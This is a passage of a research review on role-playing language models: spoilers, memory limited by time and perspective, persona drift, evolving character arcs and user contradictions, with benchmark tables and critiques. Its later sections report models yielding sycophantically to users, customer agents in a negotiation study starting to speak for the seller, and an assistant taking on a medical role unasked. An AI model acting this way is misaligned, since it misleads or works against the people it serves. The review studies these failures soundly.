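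The paper also uses "version" in two senses. Judging by the question counts, the 90 versions are continuities, each with questions from every stage of life, but the paper also calls the life stages versions. The two senses pose different problems, because an older Thor remembers what happened to the younger Thor of the same films, whereas the Thor of the comics has a different past.

A bigger problem is that the paper does not define a correct answer in the cross-version test. Suppose a model playing the Peter Parker of the comics gets a question written for the 2002 film about where his webs come from. The right answer could be the film's or the comics', or Peter could say that the question doesn't fit his life, though none of the four options allows that. If the film's answer counts as correct, a model that stays faithful to the comics should fail. The small drops in the table would then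 be evidence that most models mix versions of a character freely.

The choice of heroes may also have obscured differences between versions on the dilemmas. Ngokpol and colleagues left out antiheroes and selected characters with consistently good intentions, so two versions of one hero would often make the same moral choice.

### A character at one moment in the story

*TimeChara*, which introduced the term "point-in-time role-playing" in 2024, specifies what each character should know, so its results are easier to interpret. It has 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, who are placed at 219 moments. An earlier dataset of Harry Potter dialogues had placed characters at particular moments, but none of its 149 test items was about the future.

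| What the question concerns | Example | Expected reply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Asking first-year Harry who his wife is | He knows of no wife | 2,923 |
| A past event the character missed | Asking Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak | She was not there | 1,886 |
| A past event the character attended | Asking Ron the same thing | He saw it | 3,459 |
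| General knowledge of the past | Asking second-year Harry who Dobby is | He explains | 1,379 |
| A false claim about the past | Asking first-year Harry how he became a Slytherin | He is in Gryffindor | 1,248 |

The questions about missed events resemble RoleRef's absent-knowledge conflicts. Questions about future events are hard in a different way, because they contain nothing false about the character's life as a whole. For example, Harry does marry Ginny Weasley, but years later.

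The prompt specified the character's moment in the story and instructed each model not to mention anything later. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies using a note on what the character should know at that point. It agreed with human labels more often with these notes than when it relied on its memory of the books. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's replies that were consistent with what the character should know, on a sample of 600 questions. "Other past" combines general knowledge with false claims.

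| Method | Future | Missed event | Attended event | Other past | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Retrieval limited to earlier events | 51.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
| Hints | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Hints and limited retrieval | 95.5 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

Despite the instruction, GPT-4o failed on more than half of the questions about the future. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on future questions from 46.5 to 33.5 percent, since the search could supply passages that the character should not know. Limiting the search to earlier events raised the score to 50 percent, only 3.5 points above the prompt alone, presumably because the model still remembered the later chapters.

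The hints come from a method called Narrative-Experts. Before replying, the model works out which book and chapter the question refers to. If that point is in the character's future, the method adds a hint to the prompt saying so and telling the model not to answer. If it is in the past, the model checks whether the character took part, and the method adds a similar hint if not.

GPT-4o could evidently work out the order of events as a separate step. It often failed to do so when it only had to reply in character, much like the models in CHARM that recognised a boundary but still answered beyond it. Weaker models gained less, with GPT-3.5 rising only from 29 to 47.5 percent on future questions.

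Mistaken hints also made GPT-4o deny knowledge of events that its character had attended, which lowered that score from 90 to 83. Its personality rating fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7, partly because a character who keeps saying it doesn't know has less chance to show personality. The judge also seemed to give higher ratings to characters who shared more information, whether or not they should have known it.

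Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had models narrate interactive versions of films under rules about when they could reveal each fact. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, a model used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes well before the scene that should reveal his phobia. In *Toy Story*, before Woody had heard of Buzz Lightyear, it wrote that there was no sign of Buzz Lightyear.

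*TimeChara* tests knowledge of facts, whereas *ArcANE* (2026) tests how a character behaves at a given moment, which depends on how the character has changed.

### Giving every memory a date

Developers of character chatbots often let the model search the novel as it talks. *Living the Novel* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this produces spoilers. The search looks for passages that resemble the question, so a question about a character's first motives can bring up a passage about the character's final act. The paper's system attaches a story time to every person, relationship and event it extracts from the book. When a user talks to a character at story time t, the search can return only items dated t or earlier.

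Huang and colleagues say this memory cannot leak later events. That is true of the retrieved text, but the experiments in *TimeChara* suggest that a model that has learned the book's ending can still reveal it. Huang and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they also train the model to follow the timeline.

In *Living the Novel*, the user sets t by picking a point in the plot. *DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers t from the conversation by finding the stored events most similar to the current context and taking the latest of them as the present. This suits a scene replayed from the book. But if a user asks a character from early in the story about a late event, the closest match may be that event, and t could move forward to include it.

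Page order can also mislead about dates, because a flashback in chapter 20 may describe something the character knew in chapter 1. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR*, start from page order, look for flashbacks and move a scene only if the text supports the change. They also hide book titles and character names from the model, which keeps it from relying on what it learned about the novel in training. Developers can't hide the name and title from a chatbot that plays Captain Nemo for a reader of Jules Verne.

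Even if every fact were dated correctly, filtering by date would still include facts that a character doesn't know. By a given page of *Dracula*, the novel may have disclosed what Lucy wrote in her diary, but Dr Seward hasn't read it.

### Limiting memory to what the character could know

ReverieMem, the perspective-bounded memory in *Staying In Character*, filters by person as well as by time. A language model divides a novel into scenes and lists who was present in each. It then writes a first-person summary of each scene for every main character who was there, without access to anything later in the novel.

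The system also extracts single facts from each scene and stores them in the form

f = (s, p, o, κ, V).

The first three parts are a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Drebber", "went to" and "Euston Station". κ is the cause, if the text gives one, and V is the set of characters who could know the fact. When the model plays character c, it can search only

F(c) = {f : c is in V}.

A character can enter V in four ways. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Stangerson knows about Euston Station because he travels there with Drebber, and Jefferson Hope knows because he follows them. Information can also be public within an organisation: members of the Reform Club can see Phileas Fogg's photograph because it hangs in the club. The fourth way is common knowledge, such as how long summer evenings are in Tom Sawyer's town.

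When a question arrives, the system takes these steps:

1. It retrieves the character's own summaries of relevant scenes, up to the present moment in the story.
2. The model writes a more specific question about a missing detail, and the system searches F(c) for the answer.
3. It repeats the search until the character has enough to reply or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
4. The model writes the reply in a manner the character has shown in a similar mood. If the memories don't support an answer, the prompt tells it to admit this in the character's own voice.

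One test question for a model playing Dr Seward is where his patient went after slipping away at night. Seward found Renfield in the grounds of a deserted house, so the model should answer. Another is whom Lucy imitated in private. She had resolved to keep a diary as Mina does, but she wrote this only in her diary, so Seward wouldn't know and the model should decline. The right response could change once the characters pool their diaries later in the story.

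The benchmark has 2,442 questions that the character should answer and 1,944 that it should decline. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of A, the percentage of correct answers, and R, the percentage of correct refusals:

score = 4,386 / (2,442/A + 1,944/R).

A low value of either A or R lowers the whole score. Ordinary retrieval, which seldom declined when it should have, scored 18.9. ReverieMem scored 73.3, and the best of six other methods scored 38.7. All of them used GPT-5 mini. The researchers removed or altered one part at a time to see what each contributed.

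| System | Correct answers (%) | Correct refusals (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Without scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| Without stored facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Without limits on who knows what | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| With those limits assigned at random | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Without the stored facts, the system declined almost everything, whether or not it should have. Random limits had a similar but milder effect. With accurate limits, the system could decline what it should and still answer the rest.

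More surprisingly, correct refusals fell from 81 to 47 percent without scene summaries, even though the limits on retrieval were still in place. Without a first-person account of what the character had lived through, the model may have filled the gaps from its own memory or by guessing. That would fit *TimeChara*'s finding that restricting retrieval does little by itself.

The comparison with other methods somewhat favors ReverieMem because the labels that limit its searches also determine which questions the benchmark expects a character to decline. The other methods did not have those labels. Only the researchers themselves checked the labels, and they did not specifically test stories with unreliable narrators or witnesses who contradict one another.

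A label that marks a fact as known or unknown also can't express partial knowledge, such as seeing someone hide something without seeing what it was. In Zhang's tests on four models, deleting a hidden event from the input stopped characters from revealing it, but they then mentioned the part they could have noticed in only 32 percent of replies. When software replaced the event with a description of that visible part, they mentioned it every time. ReverieMem's first-person summaries may capture some of this partial knowledge.

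ReverieMem takes 6.4 seconds per reply, compared with 3.0 for a model that has only a character profile. The preparation is the larger burden, because the eight novels needed 12,468 labelled facts for 50 characters.

The same kind of label could separate versions of a superhero by recording which continuity each fact belongs to. Cross-version questions like those in *Beyond One World* would then have a defined answer. For example, the Peter Parker of the comics should reject a question that assumes his body makes the webs.

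## Characters that are supposed to change

Attaching a date to every fact lets a model work out what its character knows in chapter 10, but not how the character should behave there. A coward may have become braver by then, or a trusting friend may have grown suspicious. Researchers disagree about what consistency requires when a character changes. Some treat shifts in a persona's traits or values as a defect to measure and reduce. Others hold that a believable character responds to events, so a model that plays the same personality throughout the story has failed.

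### The case for a steady persona

Consistency matters most when people use personas as tools. *Stable Personas* (2026) calls it a foundational requirement for simulations used in prototype testing, teaching, therapeutic dialogue and studies of how opinions spread. If a medical school examines every student with the same simulated patient, the exam is unfair if the patient is more anxious with the fourth student than with the first.

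Most people would probably agree that a chat about chess shouldn't change a character's values. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested how often models make such changes in *Stick to your Role!* They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation on one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the model in character answered a 40-item psychological questionnaire that measures ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. The researchers asked each item separately after the same conversation, so one answer could not influence the next.

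Kovač and colleagues used two measures of stability. Within-person stability is the correlation between the order of a character's own values after one topic and their order after another. For rank-order stability, the researchers ordered all the characters by how strongly each expressed a single value, such as tradition, and correlated that order across two topics. They then averaged the correlations over all ten pairs of topics and all ten values. A result of 1 means that the order never changes, and 0 means that the order after one topic does not predict the order after another.

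An invented example shows why they compared characters instead of only scoring each one alone. The scores run from 1 to 6.

| Character | Topic | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Chess | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Gandalf | Grammar | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Sauron | Chess | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Sauron | Grammar | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Both characters put benevolence first and power last after either topic, so each has perfect within-person stability. But Sauron, the villain who wants to rule the world, has the values of a helpful assistant here. Rank-order stability reveals the problem because the tiny differences between the two characters are noise, and on all three values the character who scores higher after chess scores lower after grammar. This comparison also doesn't require correct scores to compare against, which is useful because nobody knows how many points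 Gandalf should give to tradition.

The characters played by Mixtral-8x7B, the most stable model in the study, converged on similar values as conversations grew from 3 messages to 43. As a result, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15, although within-person stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models as assistants causes this convergence.

Even in short conversations, no model exceeded 0.43 for the fictional characters or 0.50 for the real people. Human studies have found 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though those people had years in which to change and the models had only a few messages of small talk.

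Newer models do much better. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both score 0.81 on Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. The leaderboard uses a different set-up, but probably not an easier one, since Mixtral scores only 0.28 on it. Some small models still score close to zero.

A high score does not show that the personas are accurate. If every character became a little kinder after a joke, their order would stay the same. A model could also play Gandalf badly in the same way every time. For this reason, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with different ADHD profiles, separates a persona's stability from its accuracy.

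### Personality scores in a bar and after a divorce

Losing a job might give a character a reason to change, unlike a chat about chess. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models' personality scores in 12 situations. Six were locations, including a bar, a workplace and a vehicle, and six were life events: childbirth, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and unemployment. Models took a standard personality questionnaire before and after the prompt introduced each situation. The questionnaire scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, each with a maximum of 60. The researchers collected 39,240 trait records from four models and two agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model plan and act in several steps.

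Without an assigned personality, the models gave stable scores under neutral conditions, but divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism score by 11.6. A new relationship or a marriage raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion score by up to 9.3 points. One might expect a person's scores to move in the same directions.

Other changes are harder to defend. AutoGen, an agent framework running on GPT-4o-mini, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several locations, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically dropped by about 2. People don't become that much less conscientious in a restaurant, for example. Since the underlying model was the same, the framework probably caused the larger drop.

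Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities, with each trait at a low, medium or high level. The model followed these instructions well, averaging 52.5 for extraversion at the high setting and 20.9 at the low one. Adding a situation tended to move the scores towards the middle. Across locations, highly conscientious characters lost about 1.6 points of conscientiousness, while careless ones gained about 1. After a divorce, neuroticism rose by as much as 6.2 points in calm characters but fell by 2.7 in highly neurotic ones.

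Yu and colleagues read this as evidence that a preset personality shapes how a character reacts to events. But a divorce seems unlikely to make an anxious person calmer. A simpler explanation is that any additional text in the prompt weakens the persona's effect, so extreme characters become more average whatever the text describes. Scores near the top of a scale also have little room to rise.

The test's prompts encourage some of this change by telling the model to consider its surroundings when it answers. A model that reports less extraversion after a divorce may just be following that instruction.

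Yu and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the effect of life events, often to ten times the effect in people. In their table of average effects, this is true of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b are close to the human figures. In the text, however, they report drops of more than 12 points in two of Claude's traits after negative events, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.07 for divorce. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either that models exaggerate these effects or that they match people.

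Yu and colleagues accept that adapting to a situation makes a character more realistic, and they recommend explicit limits on how far its traits may move. But a single limit for all characters would be hard to set, because a change of five points might be too much after a bus ride and too little after a bereavement.

### The case for a character who changes

*ArcANE* holds that models should play characters who evolve with the story, "not maintain a fixed persona". On this view, a model that still plays Scrooge as a miser on Christmas morning is making a mistake, even though the portrayal matches his description at the start of the story.

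*ArcANE* tests for the right kind of change by giving a character the same scenario at several points in a novel. In one scenario, a former bully contacts Harry Potter ten years later and asks for help. The Harry of the first book should refuse, because he believes people who do wrong deserve punishment. In the middle of his development, he should hesitate. By the fifth book he should agree, because the death of his godfather Sirius and seeing Snape's memories have made him more forgiving.

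The development from punishment to forgiveness is one character arc. Each arc follows one kind of change in the character or in their relationship with somebody else, and divides it into phases tied to events in the book. Language models construct the arcs from two readings of each chapter, one listing important events and the other describing the character's state of mind. Another step merges the two sets. People who had read the novels used in the evaluation checked the 223 proposed arcs and kept 205.

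The first version of the benchmark covered 17 novels and 80 characters. The current one has 19 novels, 87 characters, 570 arcs and 4,854 test items, which the researchers call probes. There are three kinds of scenario:

- **From the book:** The scenario comes directly from a passage in the novel.
- **New, in the same world:** The novel never shows the situation, but it could happen there.
- **Outside that world:** The character faces a situation in another time or place.

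The last two kinds matter because a model cannot find the answer by remembering a scene. In one probe, Anna Karenina is at a harvest supper where two households are quarrelling over a strip of meadow, and a man whose favour matters to her is watching. Early in her arc, she should step between the benches and propose that the households share the meadow until the elders can measure it. Later, when she is hiding an attachment, she should offer a mild compromise with lowered eyes and avoid looking at the man for long.

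### How ArcANE scores a changing character

Every phase of a probe has a reference action and a reference thought. The model replies freely, with its reasoning, and an LLM judge gives four scores from 1 to 100:

| Score | What the judge compares |
|---|---|
| Action | Whether the character does something equivalent to the reference action |
| Reasoning | Whether the character notices, interprets and wants the same things as in the reference thought |
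| Reasoning and action together | Whether the reference thought would lead to the action in the reply |
| Trajectory | Whether the replies across all phases change in the right direction and by the right steps |

A model that always has Harry refuse the bully could do well on the first three scores in the early phase. It would lose points in the later phases and on trajectory, because its replies do not change. A model that had Harry start out forgiving and end up vengeful would also lose trajectory points, because Harry changes in the wrong direction.

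The researchers compared six ways of giving a model background, all limited to what had happened by the chapter in question. The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average over the four scores for each method.

| Background supplied | From the book | New, same world | Outside that world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and chapter only | 57.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| *TimeChara*'s hints | 57.0 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
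| Retrieved passages | 64.8 | 53.7 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
| Recent chapter summaries | 63.6 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| Summaries and passages | 65.8 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 57.7 |
| Character arc so far | 66.3 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 62.4 |

The arc scored 2.2 to 8.4 points higher overall than the next best method for all six models tested. It barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro with scenes from the book, since a search can find those passages, but it added 7.7 points outside the book's world, where a search has no passages to find.

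The hints had nearly eliminated GPT-4o's spoilers in *TimeChara*, but here they worked no better than giving the model a name and a chapter number. Keeping a character from knowing the future is evidently a different skill from portraying the character as they are at that point in the story.

To test what the arc contributes, the researchers replaced it with the arc of another character from the same novel. Two of the three models they tried then did no better than with the name and chapter alone, so the format was not enough to explain the gains. The researchers also tried a much shorter version, about 300 characters of text instead of 10,000, that named only the dimension of change and the character's current phase. It worked nearly as well as the full arc for the two models without special training on arcs. These models seem able to play a more forgiving Harry once the prompt specifies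 that he has reached that phase.

### Whose reading of the character

The benchmark is partly circular, because the same automatic process produces both the arcs in the prompt and the answers that earn points. A model given the arc may partly be learning which interpretation the judge will reward, rather than becoming more faithful to the novel.

The researchers checked for this with a small blind study of Ron Weasley. Three readers judged 15 reference answers without seeing the arc, and a majority found each one defensible. The readers also compared replies written with the arc to replies written with other background. A majority agreed on a preference in 11 of 15 pairs and chose the arc's reply in 7 of them. These included all five decided pairs about situations outside the books, but only two of the other six. The results are encouraging about the reference answers but give little evidence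 of whether readers would notice the gains.

Readers can also disagree about whether a character has changed. Of the 223 proposed arcs, the readers unanimously approved 147, approved 58 despite one objection, and rejected 18. One of the rejected arcs relied on the false claim that Fernand Mondego and Edmond Dantès never meet directly in *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

The method in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu et al., 2026) keeps the persona's attributes but estimates how important each one is in the current scene, then uses those estimates as weights to adjust the probabilities of the model's next words. A character's dry humour, for instance, might get a high weight at dinner and a very low one at a deathbed. This lets behaviour vary from scene to scene without rewriting the persona, but it doesn't obviously help with Harry, whose values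 themselves have changed.

### Does an event explain the change?

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their experiments change different things. A faithful reply should depend on the character's starting persona, the events the character has lived through, and the current question.

Kovač and colleagues keep all three the same and vary the small talk, so any systematic change in values is an error. *ArcANE* keeps P and q the same and varies E, so a reply that never changes is often wrong. Yu and colleagues also add events, but they have no reference for how a particular character should respond, so their scores can show that a personality changed but not whether it should have.

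Suppose a model plays Marta, an outgoing, patient bus driver who organises her street's summer party every year. A neighbour asks whether she will do it again.

| What came before the question | Marta's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | She agrees and starts planning | Matches the profile |
| She lost her job that morning | She asks the neighbour to find someone else this year | Justified change |
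| Twenty messages about English grammar | She asks the neighbour to find someone else this year | Drift |
| She lost her job that morning | She says that she has always hated company | Drift, despite the event |

A personality questionnaire might record the same drop in extraversion in the second and third rows, even though losing her job gives Marta a reason to withdraw and a chat about grammar does not. The job loss in the last row cannot explain her reply, because losing a job today does not change what she enjoyed last year.

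A change is consistent if an event in the story explains it for this particular character, and the character knows about the event. If Marta's employer has decided to dismiss her but hasn't told her yet, she should still be planning the party.

The first of the test's two steps is to check whether the event caused the change. This means asking the same question with the event removed, and again with an unrelated passage of the same length in its place. If Marta turns down the party only when she has lost her job, the job loss is probably the cause. If she also turns it down after the unrelated passage, the persona is weakening regardless of the event.

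The second step is to ask whether the event would affect this person in this way. The highly neurotic characters who became calmer after a divorce may well have changed because of the prompt, but their change would still fail this test. Writing down the expected response in advance, as *ArcANE* does, is safer because people can invent a reason for almost any change afterwards.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) applies a similar standard to assistants. In its example, a user tells an assistant with no clinical role about a burning sensation when urinating, and the assistant begins to diagnose and prescribe. This counts as a failure even if the medical facts are correct, because the assistant has taken on a new role without agreement or disclaimer. If they had openly agreed on the role, the change would have an explanation.

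Whether a user's statement counts as an event depends on the setting. If a user tells Marta in a storytelling game that she has just lost her job, this would normally count as a development in the plot. But in an exam with a simulated patient, a student's announcement that the patient has suddenly recovered does not change the patient's condition.

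## When the other speaker contradicts the persona

A student directly contradicts a simulated patient's profile by telling the patient that he has recovered. In *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, Koo, Kim and Lim (2026) tested how models respond to direct contradictions, using conversations adapted from PersonaChat. In one example, the user likes to play with dolls according to the profile, but then says, "I don't like playing with dolls at all."

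The profile in this study describes the user, and the model isn't playing a character. People are usually a more reliable source on their own hobbies than a system prompt, so deferring to the user may well be right here. Deferring would be wrong if a user told a model playing Gandalf that Gandalf had never been a wizard.

### Adhering, sycophantic and wavering replies

Koo and colleagues sorted the replies into three types:

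| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adhering | Keeps to the profile and disputes or questions the contradiction | The profile gives the user two cats, the user denies owning any, and the model doubts it |
| Sycophantic | Goes along with the user without objecting | The model answers the same user that not everyone has cats |
| Wavering | Avoids taking a side or mixes the two up | The model says that the user likes dolls and also doesn't like them |

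An LLM judge labelled the replies, and its labels matched human ones about 92 percent of the time. The main measure is the adherence in persona conflict (APC) score:

APC = ½ × (1 + share of adhering replies − share of sycophantic replies).

If 20 of 100 replies adhere to the profile, 78 are sycophantic and 2 waver, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.20 − 0.78), or 0.21. A model that always sides with the user scores 0, and one that always adheres to the profile scores 1. Koo and colleagues report the share of wavering replies separately.

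To build the test, GPT-4o found messages in which users mentioned something from their profile and rewrote the messages to say the opposite. The contradiction could come in a single message, after a conversation that fitted the profile, or after several earlier sessions. In two further versions, the earlier conversation contradicted the profile, either alone or together with the latest message. The table shows the APC scores, averaging the paper's two groups of cases in the last two columns.

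| Model | Single message | Latest message in a conversation | Latest message after several sessions | Earlier conversation only | Earlier conversation and latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

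All four models are old or small, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. When only the earlier conversation contradicts the profile, the user's latest message agrees with the profile. A model that always agreed with the latest message would score well in that column and badly in the others, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral come fairly close to this pattern.

The judge labeled at most 2.2 percent of replies in the first three columns as wavering, but its instructions were to avoid that label "unless absolutely necessary", which probably lowered the figure.

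### What makes a model side with the profile

All four models kept to the profile more often when Koo and colleagues rephrased the user's statements as questions. For example, instead of saying they didn't like the band Up, the user asked the model to confirm that it knew they disliked it, ending with "right?" Mistral had answered the statement by saying that tastes differ, but it answered the question by saying it thought Up was the user's favourite band. Koo and colleagues suggest that models handle questions better because they train on so many of them. Another possibility is that "right?" prompts the model to check.

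GPT-3.5 gave way most often when the contradiction concerned the user's habits, and Claude when it concerned past experiences. Adding unrelated facts to the profile tended to help with single messages but hurt in longer conversations. Asking the model to reason step by step raised GPT-3.5's average score in conversations from 0.22 to 0.29 but lowered Claude's from 0.56 to 0.47. It made little difference whether a model had used the profile correctly when nothing contradicted it.

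A higher score doesn't always mean a better reply. One user, whose profile said he was colour-blind, mentioned that he could see colours perfectly and drew very well. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 praised his drawing "despite being colorblind", which matched the profile but contradicted what he had said about his sight.

It is also hard to call the sycophantic replies disobedient, because the prompt said that the models "can refer to" the profile, which allowed them to use it but didn't require it. The prompt also told them to avoid asking questions, which ruled out the most natural response to a surprising statement about somebody's cats, asking what happened to them.

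### When the profile describes the model's own character

The latest message could plausibly influence how a model plays its own character too. The APC score counts yielding as a failure, which makes more sense in that case because the user has no special authority over Gandalf's past. The rates don't carry over, though, because a model may stick to its own character more or less consistently than it sticks to a note about the user.

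*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers gave five models political personas, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a group from a Pew Research Center survey of American voters. The models then commented on a news item for a user who expressed a left- or right-leaning opinion, was described as a member of a political group, or both. Three LLM judges placed each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

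The assigned persona explained between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in where the comments fell on the scale, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user moved a comment from its starting point. As an example with invented numbers, if a left-leaning user moves an ordinary assistant from 0 to −3, the same user would move a conservative character from about +5 to +2. The character still sounds conservative, but the persona has not made the model much harder to move.

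The other speaker can also weaken a role without denying it. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent acting as a customer negotiated with another acting as a seller over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Customer agents sometimes began to talk like the seller.

This happened in 5 to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Reasoning models did it in 32.8 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer agent that it had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Requiring a structured format for certain responses cut the rate to 9 percent. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted only conversations that ended in a completed deal, so a company that tracked only bookings would have missed the problem.

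### Interrogating a persona

A persona's own earlier answers can also contradict it. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a method from a 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, whose interrogators looked for false identities by following up on details, confronting people with outside facts and making them repeat their stories. PICON applies these techniques to personas that stand in for real people in research, so it leaves out fictional characters.

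1. A questioner, GPT-5, asks ten opening questions about matters such as year of birth, work and children.
2. It asks 40 more questions, each of which builds on earlier answers. A persona who claims to teach at Berkeley may have to give the exact code of last semester's course.
3. After each answer, GPT-5.1 picks out names and claims that a web search could check. The questioner searches for them and asks the persona to confirm that it has found the right thing, such as the right course.
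4. The questioner repeats the ten opening questions.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the whole record and checks it for contradictions.

This produces three scores. Internal consistency combines C, the share of questions that the persona really answers, with N, the share of its answers that don't contradict anything it said before:

internal consistency = 2 × C × N / (C + N).

Under this formula, a persona that never contradicts itself but answers only one question in five scores 0.33. External consistency combines in the same way the share of turns that contain something checkable and the average share of confirmed claims that the search does not refute. Retest consistency is the share of the opening questions that get the same answer the second time.

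Kim and colleagues tested eight systems, with ten personas each, and gave 63 people the same interview. Character.ai is a commercial service, and its personas in this test were real public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM use models fine-tuned to play personas. The other five systems, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, supply the persona through prompts or retrieval.

| Group | Internal | Free of contradiction (N) | Really answered (C) | External | Retest |
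|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
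| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No system matched the humans on all three scores, though some beat them on one. Character.ai did better on external consistency, and Descriptive Persona and Twin 2K 500 did better on the retest. (The humans lost points there partly by replying that they had already answered.)

Five of the eight systems also contradicted themselves less often than the humans did, but the humans led on internal consistency because they answered more of the questions. A real person can usually say when they got married, whereas an agent whose profile omits the date must invent one or avoid the question.

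Character.ai mostly answered, which led to more contradictions. It also made more checkable claims than the humans, which gave it the best external score even though the search results refuted more of them. Choosing public figures may have helped too, since the web has more information about them than about an ordinary volunteer.

Some contradictions appear only when several answers are compared. One persona gave a spouse's full name, later said the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave a wedding date in 2018. Other contradictions were more basic. A retired school librarian also claimed to work at a school, and one persona's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944 when the question was repeated.

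Kim and colleagues asked the personas the opening questions again in a new session to find out whether the long interview had caused the poor retest scores. DeepPersona gave matching answers 92 percent of the time, Character.ai 55 percent and Consistent LLM 31 percent, so the personas from the last two were unstable even without the long interview.

The human participants recruited one another, and most were Korean, so they are only a rough benchmark for people in general.

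### Characters who like to agree

Some characters would naturally give in to the other speaker. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 275 personas, ranging from a ruthless private equity partner to a monk who prays for the relief of suffering. Each model first filled in a 40-item questionnaire about every character's trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "Don't you agree?" Full agreement scored 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement scored 0.5, and full disagreement scored 0.

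The test uses deliberately debatable opinions, such as that schools should abolish grades, so it measures how readily a character agrees with a view. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't measure truthfulness or whether the character accepts a false claim.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed more. The table shows five models, with the characters split into a less agreeable half and a more agreeable half.

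| Model | No persona | Less agreeable characters | More agreeable characters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

The correlation for Llama is very strong, but its agreeable characters still agreed far less than the model did without a persona. In all nine models, even the more agreeable half of the characters scored below the plain assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona gives a model something to stay consistent with. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model tested, the correlation between agreeableness and agreement was slightly negative. The paper's abstract overstates the largest effect, giving 2.33 standard deviations when its tables show nothing above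 1.28.

A model playing a character who hates conflict may have to choose between staying in character and holding a position. If the character agrees with a user that schools should abolish grades, the reply may fit the persona very well but give the user poor feedback. Shah and colleagues recommend adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas. That suits a tutor or a counsellor, but in a novel it would change the personality of a character written as a pushover.

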